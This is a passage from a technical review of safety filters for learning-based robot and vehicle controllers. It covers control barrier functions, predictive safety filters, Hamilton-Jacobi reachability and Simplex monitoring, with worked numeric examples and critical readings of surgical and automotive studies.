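where ∇h is the direction in which h increases fastest. Software can calculate everything here except u from the present state, so the inequality simply divides the possible commands into permitted and forbidden ones. The function h counts as a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, at least one command within the limits of the motors satisfies the inequality. This requirement is much harder to check than the inequality itself.

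### The closest permitted command

At every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the barrier condition and the motor limits

Problems like this, which minimise a squared distance under linear constraints, are called quadratic programs, and computers can solve small ones in milliseconds. Suppose an instrument tip is 2 mm from the margin around a vessel and the gain is 2 per second, so the tip may approach at up to 4 mm/s. If the policy proposes 6 mm/s towards the vessel and 3 mm/s along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 4 mm/s and leaves the second unchanged. If the policy proposes approaching at 3 mm/s, the filter changes nothing.

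The designer chooses how the filter measures which safe action is closest to the one the learned controller proposed. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) treats a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration as equal to a change of about 0.32 radians per second in steering rate. With other weights, a car might swerve where it now brakes.

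### Subtracting the error bound

The real system also has the unknown part d, which can push h down faster than the model predicts. If the size of d is at most E, its worst effect on dh/dt is −‖∇h‖E. The robust version of the condition subtracts this in advance:

∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h‖E + γh ≥ 0

For the instrument tip, h is the distance to the margin, so ‖∇h‖ is 1. Suppose the engineer assumes that tissue movement and cable errors can bring the tip and the vessel together at up to 0.5 mm/s. With h at 2 mm, the permitted speed towards the vessel is

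v ≤ 2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 mm/s

At 0.25 mm the tip is no longer allowed to advance, and at the margin it must retreat at 0.5 mm/s to cancel the worst-case drift.

Now suppose the true drift is 3 mm/s and the policy keeps pushing towards the vessel. The distance then changes at the rate

dh/dt = −(2h − 0.5) − 3 = −2h − 2.5

The tip enters the margin after about half a second and settles where this rate is zero, at h = −1.25 mm. If the margin is 2 mm wide, the tip ends up 0.75 mm from the vessel wall. At every step, the quadratic program has a solution that satisfies the robust condition as calculated, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the assumed drift.

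The tip's final depth inside the margin is the excess drift divided by the gain. A gain of 5 per second would reduce it to 0.5 mm, and a gain of 1 would increase it to 2.5 mm, which is past the vessel wall. But a high gain also lets the tip approach faster, which leaves less time to correct for delays. In a simulated path-following test by Hu and colleagues, raising the gain from 5 to 25 cut the average distance to a no-go zone from 99 to 48 mm.

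For cars, the largest source of drift is often tyre grip. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) presents a filter that doesn't need an accurate estimate of road friction. It compares the car's measured response with a simple vehicle model and adjusts the safety margin to the differences, giving particular weight to the worst cases. This should help on a uniformly slippery road, but the filter can't detect ice ahead because the car's response depends only on the surface it is already on.

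### A filter around learned surgical policies

Hu and colleagues applied the robust condition to surgery in *SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy). They first trained a small network to predict how the instrument's position and orientation change with each command. The model is a neural ordinary differential equation, meaning that the network outputs a rate of change. The training data for each task consisted of 100 simulated demonstrations of 100 steps each.

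Their filter enforces two constraints at once. One keeps the instrument tip out of a sphere or cylinder. The other keeps the robot near its demonstrations, where the learned model should be most accurate:

b(s) = d² − ‖s − s_nearest‖²

Here, s is the current state, s_nearest is the closest state in the demonstrations, and d is the allowed distance. For both constraints, the filter subtracts an error bound and takes the worst case over a small range of states around s.

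They tested the filter on three policies in a simulator. DEX learned by reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations, a diffusion policy imitated demonstrations by turning random noise into a command in several steps, and a third policy followed a planned path. They ran each combination of policy, task and zone 60 times. The table shows the results for DEX, which had no collisions in any setting with the filter on.

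| Task | Zone | Runs with a collision, no filter | Completed without collision, no filter | Completed without collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | Cylinder | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reach a needle | Sphere | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Retrieve gauze | Cylinder | 72% | 12% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze | Sphere | 50% | 40% | 82% |
| Pick up a needle | Cylinder | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up a needle | Sphere | 98% | 0% | 62% |
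| Move a block between pegs | Cylinder | 57% | 32% | 65% |
| Move a block between pegs | Sphere | 58% | 27% | 55% |

The filter lowered completion rates in some tasks. If collisions are ignored, DEX picked up the needle in 94% of runs without the filter, compared with 62% when it had to avoid the sphere. The diffusion policy did much worse with the filter, safely completing only 12% of needle-picking runs. Its collision rate fell from nearly 100% to 5% or less, but in more than 80% of runs it neither collided nor finished.

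Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that a robot that starts safe stays safe. With the filter on, however, the diffusion policy and the path follower collided in 9 of their 16 settings, in up to 18% of runs. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore have failed in the runs with collisions.

The error bound is the assumption most likely to fail, because it is measured. Hu and colleagues used the largest prediction error they observed while a policy ran, and the theorem assumes that no later error exceeds it. When DEX reached for a needle near the cylinder, switching on the filter quadrupled the largest error in the predicted rate of change. When the diffusion policy moved a block near the sphere, that error grew elevenfold. The filter pushes the robot away from its usual path, so a bound measured without the filter may be far too small.

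The proof relies on the second constraint to keep the error within the bound. Holding the robot near the demonstrations does this only if the error can't grow quickly between demonstrated states, and the proof includes no limit on that growth. The allowed distance d also seems large, at 0.5, since the straight path in the tests was only 0.35 m long. If the positions are in metres, the constraint would rarely have restricted the robot.

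The learned model and the DEX policy then ran unchanged on a da Vinci Research Kit, with zones up to 40 mm in radius between the robot and its target. Over 10 trials, the robot entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it. Ten trials without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as about 26%. In a further test on an artificial lung, the path follower cut along a planned line and detoured around a sphere that represented a critical structure. All the zones were stationary, so the experiments do not test the filter against moving tissue. The zones were also set by hand, and detecting them from camera images is left for future work.

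### Cutting around tumours without a full robot model

In their framework for removing early tumours from the digestive tract, Kim and colleagues avoid learning the robot's dynamics. Their quadratic program chooses a velocity for the instrument tip, and a second controller makes the robot follow it. For each tumour, with the tip at distance D from its centre and a cutting margin r, the velocity v has to satisfy

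n·v ≥ −γ(D − r)

where n points from the tumour to the tip. This requires no knowledge of masses or friction, so Kim and colleagues call the method model-free.

The guarantee requires the second controller to shrink the difference between the chosen and actual velocities exponentially, at a rate λ greater than γ, and the initial difference to be small enough given the tip's distance from the boundary. Otherwise the tip could cross the boundary before slowing down. Kim and colleagues chose the controller's settings by trial in simulation, and suggest estimating λ from data in future.

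The method was tested in MATLAB on a simulated three-jointed endoscopic robot. The planned cut passed through marking points around a tumour, some of which were deliberately misplaced to simulate human error. The three scenarios were one tumour with two bad points; two neighbouring tumours, with a bad point inside the boundary of the one to be preserved; and the same pair with two more bad points at the tumour to be removed. In all three, the robot's tip left the planned path where necessary and stayed outside the boundaries.

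These are useful checks of the mathematics, but the simulation left out most of what makes endoscopy difficult. The software was given the position and size of each tumour, and the tissue exerted no force on the tip. The controller also needs the tip's actual velocity, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure on a cable-driven endoscope. Errors in the velocity measurement therefore replace errors in the model of the robot's dynamics.

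Kim and colleagues argue that tissue forces would count as a disturbance, which their controller tolerates. But the theorem they use, input-to-state safety, guarantees only that the tip stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. The enlargement grows with the disturbance, and is 1.25 mm in the vessel example. For a real system, developers would have to show that it is smaller than the cutting margin.

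### When distance is the wrong barrier

For a slow instrument, the distance to a vessel can serve as h, but a fast car can be well clear of an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a network to represent h. They labelled a state as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated for 1.5 seconds with realistic steering and motor limits, kept the car clear. This changed the label of 0.34% of the states outside obstacles at speeds below 1 m/s, and 4.37% at speeds above 4 m/s.

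The car's dynamics were also learned from data. Tyre forces level off as a tyre starts to slide, so the effect of a steering command isn't linear. The filter therefore treats the current command as part of the state and chooses how fast it changes, which makes the barrier condition linear in that rate of change.

Vamsi and colleagues simulated a small racing car on 200 cluttered tracks that they had not used for tuning. A planner that samples many possible manoeuvres proposed the commands. They compared their filter with a conventional barrier filter based on a simpler vehicle model that ignores tyre slip.

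| Speed | Filter | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | None | 172 | 1 | 27 |
| 3.5 m/s | Simple vehicle model | 122 | 58 | 20 |
| 3.5 m/s | Learned | 166 | 0 | 34 |
| 4.0 m/s | None | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | Simple vehicle model | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| 4.0 m/s | Learned | 169 | 0 | 31 |

The filter with the wrong vehicle model was far more dangerous than no filter. It often changed acceptable commands to satisfy a condition that did not apply to this car. With the learned filter, unsafe runs at 4.0 m/s fell from 12 to zero, but stalls rose from 20 to 31.

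This evidence is also empirical. The network scored 1.7% of the unsafe test states near obstacles as safe. Vamsi and colleagues raised the threshold until this rate was zero, but the network could still make errors on other states. At 6 m/s, the method failed. The front tyres had reached their grip limit, the calculated effect of steering changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall.

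Some constraints, such as not spilling an open bag, have no obvious formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that learn safety values from camera images. The network that estimates these values usually learns from the cautious movements of a safety policy, but the filter uses it to evaluate a task policy that reaches other states and tries other commands. Its estimates are therefore poor in the cases the filter most needs to check. Older filters of this type avoid relying on precise estimates by switching completely to the safety policy near danger. In one test, such a filter prevented a spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

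### When no command satisfies every constraint

A large error bound can leave the filter with no permitted command. Suppose an instrument works in a narrow gap between the margins around a vessel and a nerve, with a gain of 2 per second and a possible drift of 3 mm/s in either direction. Near the vessel the robust condition requires the tip to move away, and near the nerve it requires the opposite. Adding the two conditions shows that they are compatible only if

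2 × (distance to vessel margin + distance to nerve margin) ≥ 2 × 3

so the gap has to be at least 3 mm wide. In a narrower one, the quadratic program has no solution anywhere, even if the instrument could in reality work there safely.

Limited brakes can cause the same problem even when the model is exact. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, with the gap as h and a gain of 2 per second, the barrier condition limits the speed in m/s to twice the gap in metres. The car may therefore still drive at 10 m/s when the gap is 5 m, but if its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 m to stop. Keeping its speed at twice the gap would require braking at 20 m/s². A gain of 0.6 per second would avoid this at 10 m/s, but the car would have to start slowing when the gap is 16.7 m, twice its stopping distance.

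One response is to let the filter violate the barrier condition slightly, with a large penalty in the quadratic program. Vamsi and colleagues do this while treating the limits on steering and acceleration as absolute. Their program therefore always has a solution that the car can carry out, but that solution may not be safe. Training a network to respect motor limits through penalties is less reliable. On a simple benchmark, a filter trained this way stayed within the limits in only 53% of runs, compared with 100% for Vamsi and colleagues' filter, although it reached the goal more often (89% against 71%).

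Xu and colleagues instead build the stopping distance into the barrier. Their filter predicts what would happen if every car braked fully to a standstill along its route, and the barrier function h is the smallest clearance during that stop. The filter permits a command if, after one step of it, full braking would still keep every car clear. If full braking is safe now, it will still be safe after one step of braking, so the filter always has at least one command it can permit.

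They applied this to learned policies for connected cars at a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen. Without a filter, even policies trained with a reward based on the new barrier had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on and 0.59 on the other map. In a simulation based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 km, filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

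The proof requires every car to broadcast its state and route without delay, run the same filter and move exactly as the model predicts. Pedestrians and ordinary drivers do none of this. A wet road that halves braking deceleration from 6 to 3 m/s² would double the stopping distance and invalidate the prediction. Stopping a surgical instrument is a natural counterpart to braking, but it keeps the tip safe only if the tissue doesn't move towards it.

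When the filter finds no safe command because the model is too uncertain, more data can help it find one. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to calculate lower and upper bounds on dh/dt for each command. If at least one command's lower bound satisfies the barrier condition, the filter works as usual. If none does, the controller briefly applies the command with the highest upper bound, measures the result, updates the model and checks again.

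Suppose the tip is 2 mm from the margin, so dh/dt must be at least −4 mm/s. The model gives a range for dh/dt of −6 to 2 mm/s for holding still and −5 to 7 mm/s for pulling back. Neither command is provably safe because both ranges extend below −4 mm/s, so the controller pulls back. If the measurement narrows the range for pulling back to between 3 and 5 mm/s, pulling back becomes a permitted command.

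Capone and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, this search succeeds before the system leaves the safe set. In a simulation of one car following another, the controller started with almost no information about the car, and after about 6 seconds the filter always had a permitted command available. In a quadcopter simulation, this took about 2 seconds. As far as they know, their method is the first to guarantee safety with so little initial information and no backup controller.

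The proof assumes that a safe command always exists, with some margin, and that the engineer knows a limit on the roughness of the unknown function. The second assumption is the usual weak point of Gaussian process bounds. The method also has to measure and learn very quickly. The main simulations took up to 100,000 measurements per second, and at lower rates the system sometimes left the safe set, though less often than with random exploration. A car at 24 m/s moves 0.24 mm between measurements at 100,000 measurements per second, but 24 cm at 100 per second. A surgical robot using this method would run its first few trials on the patient.

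### When the state estimate is wrong

All these filters calculate h from an estimated state. If the software places the tip 1 mm farther from the vessel than it is, the tip can settle 1 mm inside the margin, even if the assumed drift is exactly right. Hu and colleagues check a range of states around the estimate, but they base the size of that range on the learned model's error in predicting the next state. An error in the camera image or the joint readings could be much larger.

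Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a term to the barrier condition that makes it robust to errors in the state estimate. Engineers can design this term without knowing how large the errors are. A fixed term can make the robot needlessly cautious when the estimate is good, so *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts the term during operation, raising it only near the edge of the safe set. In an experiment without such a term, a robot drove off its platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. A tunable version without the online adjustment did about as well as the adaptive one in simulation, but it broke the safety constraint when the estimation error changed over time.

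### Safe but stuck

A filter can also stop the robot in a safe place short of its goal. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a round no-go zone and the policy always heads straight for it. At the edge of the zone, the filter removes the forward part of the command. The command has no sideways part, so the robot stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that such points can attract a robot from a whole region of starting positions. When the policy was trained together with the filter, every simulated run reached the goal. For simple linear policies, one sticking point always remains, but at best it is unstable, so a small disturbance frees the robot.

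The choice of barrier can cause the same problem. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, a plain filter stopped a wheeled robot at the first obstacle, even with a perfect state estimate. The filter's condition involved the robot's speed but not its turning rate, so it could slow the robot but not steer it away. Adding a term that depends on the robot's heading fixed this. A surgical instrument stuck beside a vessel can often wait for the surgeon, but a car stuck in a junction blocks other traffic.

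## Predictive safety filters and reachable sets

A barrier filter based only on distance can let a car go too fast to avoid a collision by braking. A predictive safety filter avoids this by permitting a command only if it can find a plan that begins with that command, meets every constraint on the way and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. For a car, that state could be standing still.

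### Searching for a backup plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe such a filter for reinforcement learning. At every time step, it looks for N commands that

minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖

subject to the system model, the motor limits, the safety constraints at every step, and a final state in a known safe set, the terminal set. Only the first command, u₀, counts in the objective, because the filter expects to replace the others at the next step. The algorithm has three cases:

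1. If the filter finds a plan of N steps, it applies the first command. This is the policy's own command whenever a valid plan can start with it.
2. If no such plan exists, the filter looks for one that ends when the last valid plan would have ended. This plan is one step shorter after each failure.
3. If the last valid plan has run out, the system is in the terminal set, and a simple controller designed for that set takes over.

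Consider a car travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m behind a stationary vehicle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and receives a command every 0.5 seconds. The policy proposes to hold speed. Holding speed for one step would leave 10 m, exactly enough to stop, so the filter finds a valid plan (hold for one step, then brake for four) and lets the car continue. Half a second later, the policy proposes to hold speed again. Every valid plan now starts with full braking, so the filter overrides the policy and brakes.

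### Why a valid plan leads to another

Suppose first that the system model is exact. After the first command of a valid plan, the system is where the plan predicted. The remaining N − 1 commands still lead to the terminal set without breaking a constraint, so the filter has at least one valid plan at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. In the terminal set, the simple controller keeps the system safe for as long as necessary. This argument assumes nothing about the policy, so it holds even if the policy is untrained or malicious.

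The safety argument holds only if there is a valid plan at the start, the model error stays within a bound at every step rather than just on average, and the terminal set is safe. Standing still, for example, is safe for a car in a car park but not for one on a railway crossing.

The search must also finish in time. For nonlinear systems, a solver may miss its deadline or fail to find a plan that exists. The filter can then replay the stored commands from the last valid plan, but model error makes the system drift from that plan, so the commands need correcting. Because Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter solves a new problem at every step, their proof requires only that a suitable correcting controller exists, whereas a filter that replays stored commands must have that controller available to run.

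Even a small violation of the assumed error bound can leave the filter without a plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem for this case. It penalises constraint violations rather than forbidding them, so it always has a solution. That solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works, but the system may violate a constraint before it gets there.

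### Tightening the limits along the plan

To allow for model error, the filter plans with stricter limits than the real ones. The margin grows along the plan because errors accumulate.

Suppose the car at 10 m/s is now 10.5 m from the stationary vehicle. It plans to brake at 5 m/s² and would stop after 10 m, but at each step it may end up as much as 0.2 m farther forward than predicted. Its brakes can reach 7 m/s², and this reserve lets it remove half of any deviation during the following step. The margin after i steps is then

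0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5ⁱ⁻¹) metres

| Step | Planned distance travelled | Margin without correction | Margin with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 | 7.5 m | 0.4 m | 0.3 m |
| 3 | 9.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.35 m |
| 4 | 10 m | 0.8 m | 0.375 m |

Correction reduces the distance the car needs from 10.8 m to 10.375 m, which makes valid a plan that the filter would otherwise reject.

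These margins also keep the remaining plan valid after an error. Once the car completes the first step, the old second step becomes the new first step, and its required margin drops from 0.3 m to 0.2 m. The spare 0.1 m equals what remains of a 0.2 m error after one correction. At every later step, the spare margin likewise equals the error that remains.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use the same kind of sum and also tighten the limits on the commands to keep some braking in reserve. They prove that for any chosen tightening, a small enough model error keeps the system safe with the required probability. The theorem does not give a number for the permitted error, which they suggest finding by simulation.

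The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. At first, the model had data only from around the hanging position. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of experience, the policy swung the pendulum up without breaking the limit. Without the filter, it broke the limit. However, the filter used one standard deviation as its error bound, and normally distributed errors exceed that about a third of the time. The test therefore illustrates the algorithm but does not establish a high probability of safety.

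The pendulum example also shows why plans can't be arbitrarily long. The chosen settings tightened the limits by 2% after one step and by 38% after 20, and would leave no permitted state after 58.

### A game against the worst disturbance

A predictive filter looks for one safe plan from the present state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead calculates in advance every state from which the system can stay safe. It treats safety as a game between two players. The controller chooses commands to stay as far inside the constraints as possible, and the disturbance, which stands for everything the model leaves out, tries to force a violation. If h is positive while the constraints hold, the value of the game is

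V(x) = the lowest value of h at any future time, starting from x, when both players play as well as they can

The system can stay safe under any disturbance in the assumed range if it starts in a state with V(x) ≥ 0. If it starts in any other state, the worst disturbance in that range can force a violation. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest possible safe set for that range.

For a car behind a stationary vehicle, h is the gap. If the road surface determines whether the brakes deliver 4 or 6 m/s², the worst disturbance always chooses 4, so

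V = gap − v²/(2 × 4)

At 10 m/s and a gap of 15 m, V is 2.5 m. At 12 m/s it is −3 m, and the car can no longer be sure of stopping. The formula is this simple because the best strategy for each player is obvious. In general, V has to satisfy a partial differential equation, which a computer solves by working backwards in time from the constraints:

min { h(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0

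The computer usually stores V on a grid covering all combinations of the state variables, so the memory and computation required grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and four require 100 million. Six variables, such as the position and velocity of an instrument tip in three dimensions, require a trillion points, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A drone with 12 state variables would require 10²⁴ points.

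Some systems split into smaller parts that hardly affect each other, so engineers can solve a small problem for each part. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys another solution, training a network to approximate V. This avoids the grid, but the safe set is then only as reliable as the network.

### Learning the disturbance during operation

The assumed range of disturbances can be too narrow to guarantee safety, or so wide that hardly any safe states are left. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues proposed learning the range from data in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017 preprint, journal version 2019). Their method fits a Gaussian process to the difference between predicted and measured motion, uses its uncertainty band as the range of disturbances, and recalculates V as data arrive. The learned policy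 controls the system while V is positive. At the edge of the safe set, the controller instead applies the command that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance.

This switch is cruder than choosing the closest permitted command, but Fisac and colleagues preferred it because it moves the system away from danger as quickly as possible, which helps if the model is slightly wrong.

They also proved that the disturbance range doesn't have to be right everywhere. If it is correct everywhere on one contour of V, such as the points where V = 2, the controller can keep the system inside that contour even if the range is wrong closer to the constraints. The software therefore keeps comparing measurements with predictions. If they disagree too much, the safety controller takes over earlier, on a contour farther from the constraints.

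Fisac and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor that learned by trial and error to follow a vertical path near the ground. It never crashed while learning, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. When the researchers switched on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered, the check detected the mismatch and the quadrotor retreated. Without the check, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground. Like the model monitor in verified sandboxing, the check can react only after the disturbance has begun.

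The framework also assumes that the disturbance depends on the state but not on the command. This assumption fits poorly when a car's steering responds less than expected, because the error grows with the steering angle. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) therefore lets the disturbance depend on both. It trains an ensemble of five networks and sets the disturbance's range to three standard deviations of their predictions.

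With 300 training samples from a simulated pendulum, their safe set lay entirely inside the true one, but the set calculated from the ensemble's average prediction alone did not. Conformal prediction gave an empty safe set because it used the same error bound for every state, and that bound had to be large enough to cover the regions where the model was least accurate.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal also tested their method on a small wheeled robot that carried a load and had to stay inside a rectangle. The robot left the rectangle from both starting points with the controller based on the average prediction, but stayed inside from two nearby starting points with their controller. A filter based on a standard car model also failed in the one run they describe, while their filter succeeded. These are very few runs, and they acknowledge that the method does not scale well to systems with more state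 variables. Gaussian processes also remain in use, for example in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026).

### Predictive filters with neural-network models

Predictive filters work better with many state variables because they check one plan at a time and need no grid. But most have relied on engineering equations or on Gaussian processes, which are slow with large datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of neural networks that each predict both the next state and the size of the random noise.

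A planner that searches through such a model tends to find its mistakes. If the networks wrongly predict that a drone can turn on the spot, a plan that relies on this may look like the best one. The filter, called UPSi, therefore restricts plans to states and commands where

noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions) ≥ ξ

The experiments used a threshold ξ of 0.7 or 0.9. A weakness of the ratio is that it allows more disagreement where the networks predict more noise.

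UPSi surrounds each plan with a tube that should contain every path the system might take, and it requires the whole tube to meet the constraints. In a test on a simulated cart that balances a pole, the tube contained all 100,000 simulated paths, but the test used known values for quantities that engineers often can't determine, such as how sharply the dynamics can bend. For the main experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler tube and dropped the correcting controller, so the formal guarantee no longer held.

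The UPSi paper compares UPSi with an earlier filter that also used an ensemble but did not restrict plans to familiar states. The table shows how often each filter found no valid plan during training, and UPSi's average solver time, given as a range across eight training runs.

| Simulated task | State variables | No plan, UPSi | No plan, earlier filter | UPSi's solver time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
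| Pendulum | 2 | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.68 s |
| Drone | 12 | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10.0–25.8 s |

UPSi also led to fewer constraint violations, and the policies learned the tasks about as well as without a filter. However, the drone's tube was sized to contain only 40% of the predicted outcomes. Predictive filters avoid the enormous grids that reachability analysis needs, but with a learned model of 12 state variables they are still far too slow to use in flight, because a real drone cannot wait 10 seconds for its next command.

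### Policies that propose several manoeuvres

A filter that stays close to one proposed manoeuvre can get stuck when an obstacle blocks it. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) studied a car that could park in any of four spaces. Learned policies proposed one path to each space and weighted each path by how promising it looked. The filter treats these paths as peaks of a probability distribution and looks for the permitted path with the highest probability. If a wall blocks the path at the highest peak, the best permitted path may lie near another peak, in which case the car turns towards a different space without an explicit rule for switching.

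The table shows how many of 50 simulated runs ended in a parking space. In half of the scenarios, a wall blocked the side the policy initially preferred.

| Filter | Wall, 1 s plan | Wall, 2 s plan | No wall, 1 s plan | No wall, 2 s plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the most promising path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Filters each path separately and picks the best | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Jun and Joa's filter | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

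None of the filters led to a collision, so they differed in usefulness. With four candidate paths, the new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a fast desktop computer, just within the 100 milliseconds between commands.

The filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that it does not guarantee a valid plan at the next step. The consequences don't show up in their car model, because it can stop from 3 m/s in a single 0.1-second step. A real car that brakes at 6 m/s² would need half a second and 0.75 m. With such brakes, a plan could end at full speed, too close to a wall to stop. The obstacles also stood still, unlike pedestrians in a car park.

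### A filter trained without an explicit model

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the system model from the filter's calculations. For a linear system, a predictive filter is a quadratic program whose coefficients engineers derive from the model. Yin and colleagues keep the form of the program but learn most of the coefficients by trial and error, with penalties for violating constraints and for changing the proposed command. Training also favours programs that are easy to solve, so ten iterations of a simple solver are usually enough.

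The filters were tested on a simulated cart with a pole, with increasingly strong disturbances added to the commands. The learned filter had no violations in 100 runs under each condition. At the strongest disturbance level, the ordinary predictive filter failed because its solver found no valid plan. At the next level down, when the cart had to follow a moving target, the pole or cart was outside its limits in 68% of steps with the ordinary filter, compared with 23% with no filter. The learned filter needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, while the ordinary filter needed 2.2 million.

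The comparison favours the learned filter because it trained on the full nonlinear simulation, while the ordinary filter planned with a linear approximation. The learned filter also had to break constraints during training in a simulator, which is itself a system model.

Yin and colleagues also give a test that can certify the finished filter. The test checks whether any state in the safe set, combined with any proposed command, could lead out of the set in one step. To predict that step, the test needs an exact linear model of the system, although the filter itself runs without one. The resulting proof would therefore not cover the nonlinear cart on which they tested the filter.

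### A surgical camera that plans ahead

Wang and colleagues apply several of these ideas to a surgical robot. Their controller moves the camera to keep an instrument within a circle on the surgeon's screen. It chooses the camera's movements itself, so it is not a separate filter. It plans ten steps ahead, uses a barrier condition for visibility, and learns the error of its motion model with a Gaussian process.

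The permitted circle shrinks along the plan, as in constraint tightening, but the amount depends on a probabilistic bound on the error rather than a worst-case one. The controller treats errors at different steps as independent and adds their variances, so a standard deviation of 5 pixels after one step becomes 15 after nine. With a circle of radius 400 pixels and a required probability of 99%, the predicted position must stay within 388 pixels of the centre after one step and 365 after nine. A worst-case bound that adds the errors themselves would shrink the circle three times as much by the ninth step. However, errors that always point the same way, such as those from a stretched cable, do add up like that, so the controller depends on the Gaussian process to learn and remove them.

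In simulation, the instrument was in view 61.7% of the time without a visibility constraint, 98.97% with one, and 99.98% when the controller also learned the model error. Learning the model error had a larger effect on accuracy, reducing the average tracking error by 77%.

In the hardware experiments, the task was to visit three small spheres sewn into a surgical drape to represent lymph nodes. The new controller leaves the camera still until the target approaches the edge of the view. On the first part of the task, it kept the target visible 99.98% of the time. A controller that constantly centred the view kept it visible 100% of the time, but with about 20 times as much camera motion by the researchers' measure, which made the picture shake. The experiments didn't reproduce breathing, bleeding or smoke, so they provide little evidence about visibility in a living patient.

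### Choosing between the three approaches

| | Barrier function | Predictive filter | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | Find a valid barrier function | Find a terminal set and a controller for it | Calculate V for every state |
| Work at each step | A small quadratic program | A search over a whole plan | Look up V and the safe command |
| Model needed | Rate of change at the present state, with an error bound | Predictions over the whole plan, with an error bound | The range of disturbances at every state |
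| Safe set | Depends on the barrier, often too small | Grows as the plan gets longer, until the margins become too large | The largest for the assumed disturbances |

The simple distance barrier can be much more cautious than a predictive filter. For a car travelling at 10 m/s with maximum braking of 6 m/s², the barrier made the car start slowing at 16.7 m, twice its stopping distance. Reachability or a predictive filter with an exact model would let it wait until 8.3 m. A barrier based on the stopping distance would too, but somebody has to find such a barrier for each system, which is much harder for a deforming organ than for a car on a straight road.

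This freedom requires more computation, because a predictive filter's plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s takes five seconds to stop, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, while Jun and Joa planned at most 20 steps. A larger terminal set shortens the plan. For example, if the car has a proven controller for every speed below 10 m/s, the filter only has to plan the first 3.3 seconds of braking.

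Hardware tests are rare. The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues, the wheeled robot with the ensemble and the surgical camera were real machines, and the models used to control them all had few variables. The 2018 predictive filter and the three filters from 2026 ran only in simulation. Frauenknecht and colleagues cite real-world successes with predictive filters, but those filters relied on engineering equations rather than learned networks.

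Reachability analysis is practical for a car keeping its distance in one lane, because the gap and two speeds describe most of the problem. A predictive filter suits manoeuvres among many obstacles if the car's computer can finish the search in time. A slow instrument near a fixed no-go zone needs little more than a barrier function. Soft tissue is the hardest case for all three methods. It has far too many state variables for grid-based reachability, and planning several seconds ahead requires predicting how the organ will move after a cut the robot has not yet made.

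## Monitoring, safe stops and human takeover

A safety filter checks commands against a system model, so it offers little protection once the model stops fitting, for example when a needle slips or smoke covers the lens. Engineers can prepare for this with Simplex, which combines a learning-based controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler, trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

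### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Suppose an instrument tip approaches a no-go zone at up to 30 mm/s, the trusted controller can slow it at 300 mm/s², and the monitor checks the distance every 0.02 seconds. The tip needs 1.5 mm to stop and can travel 0.6 mm before the next check, so the monitor must switch as soon as the distance falls below 2.1 mm.

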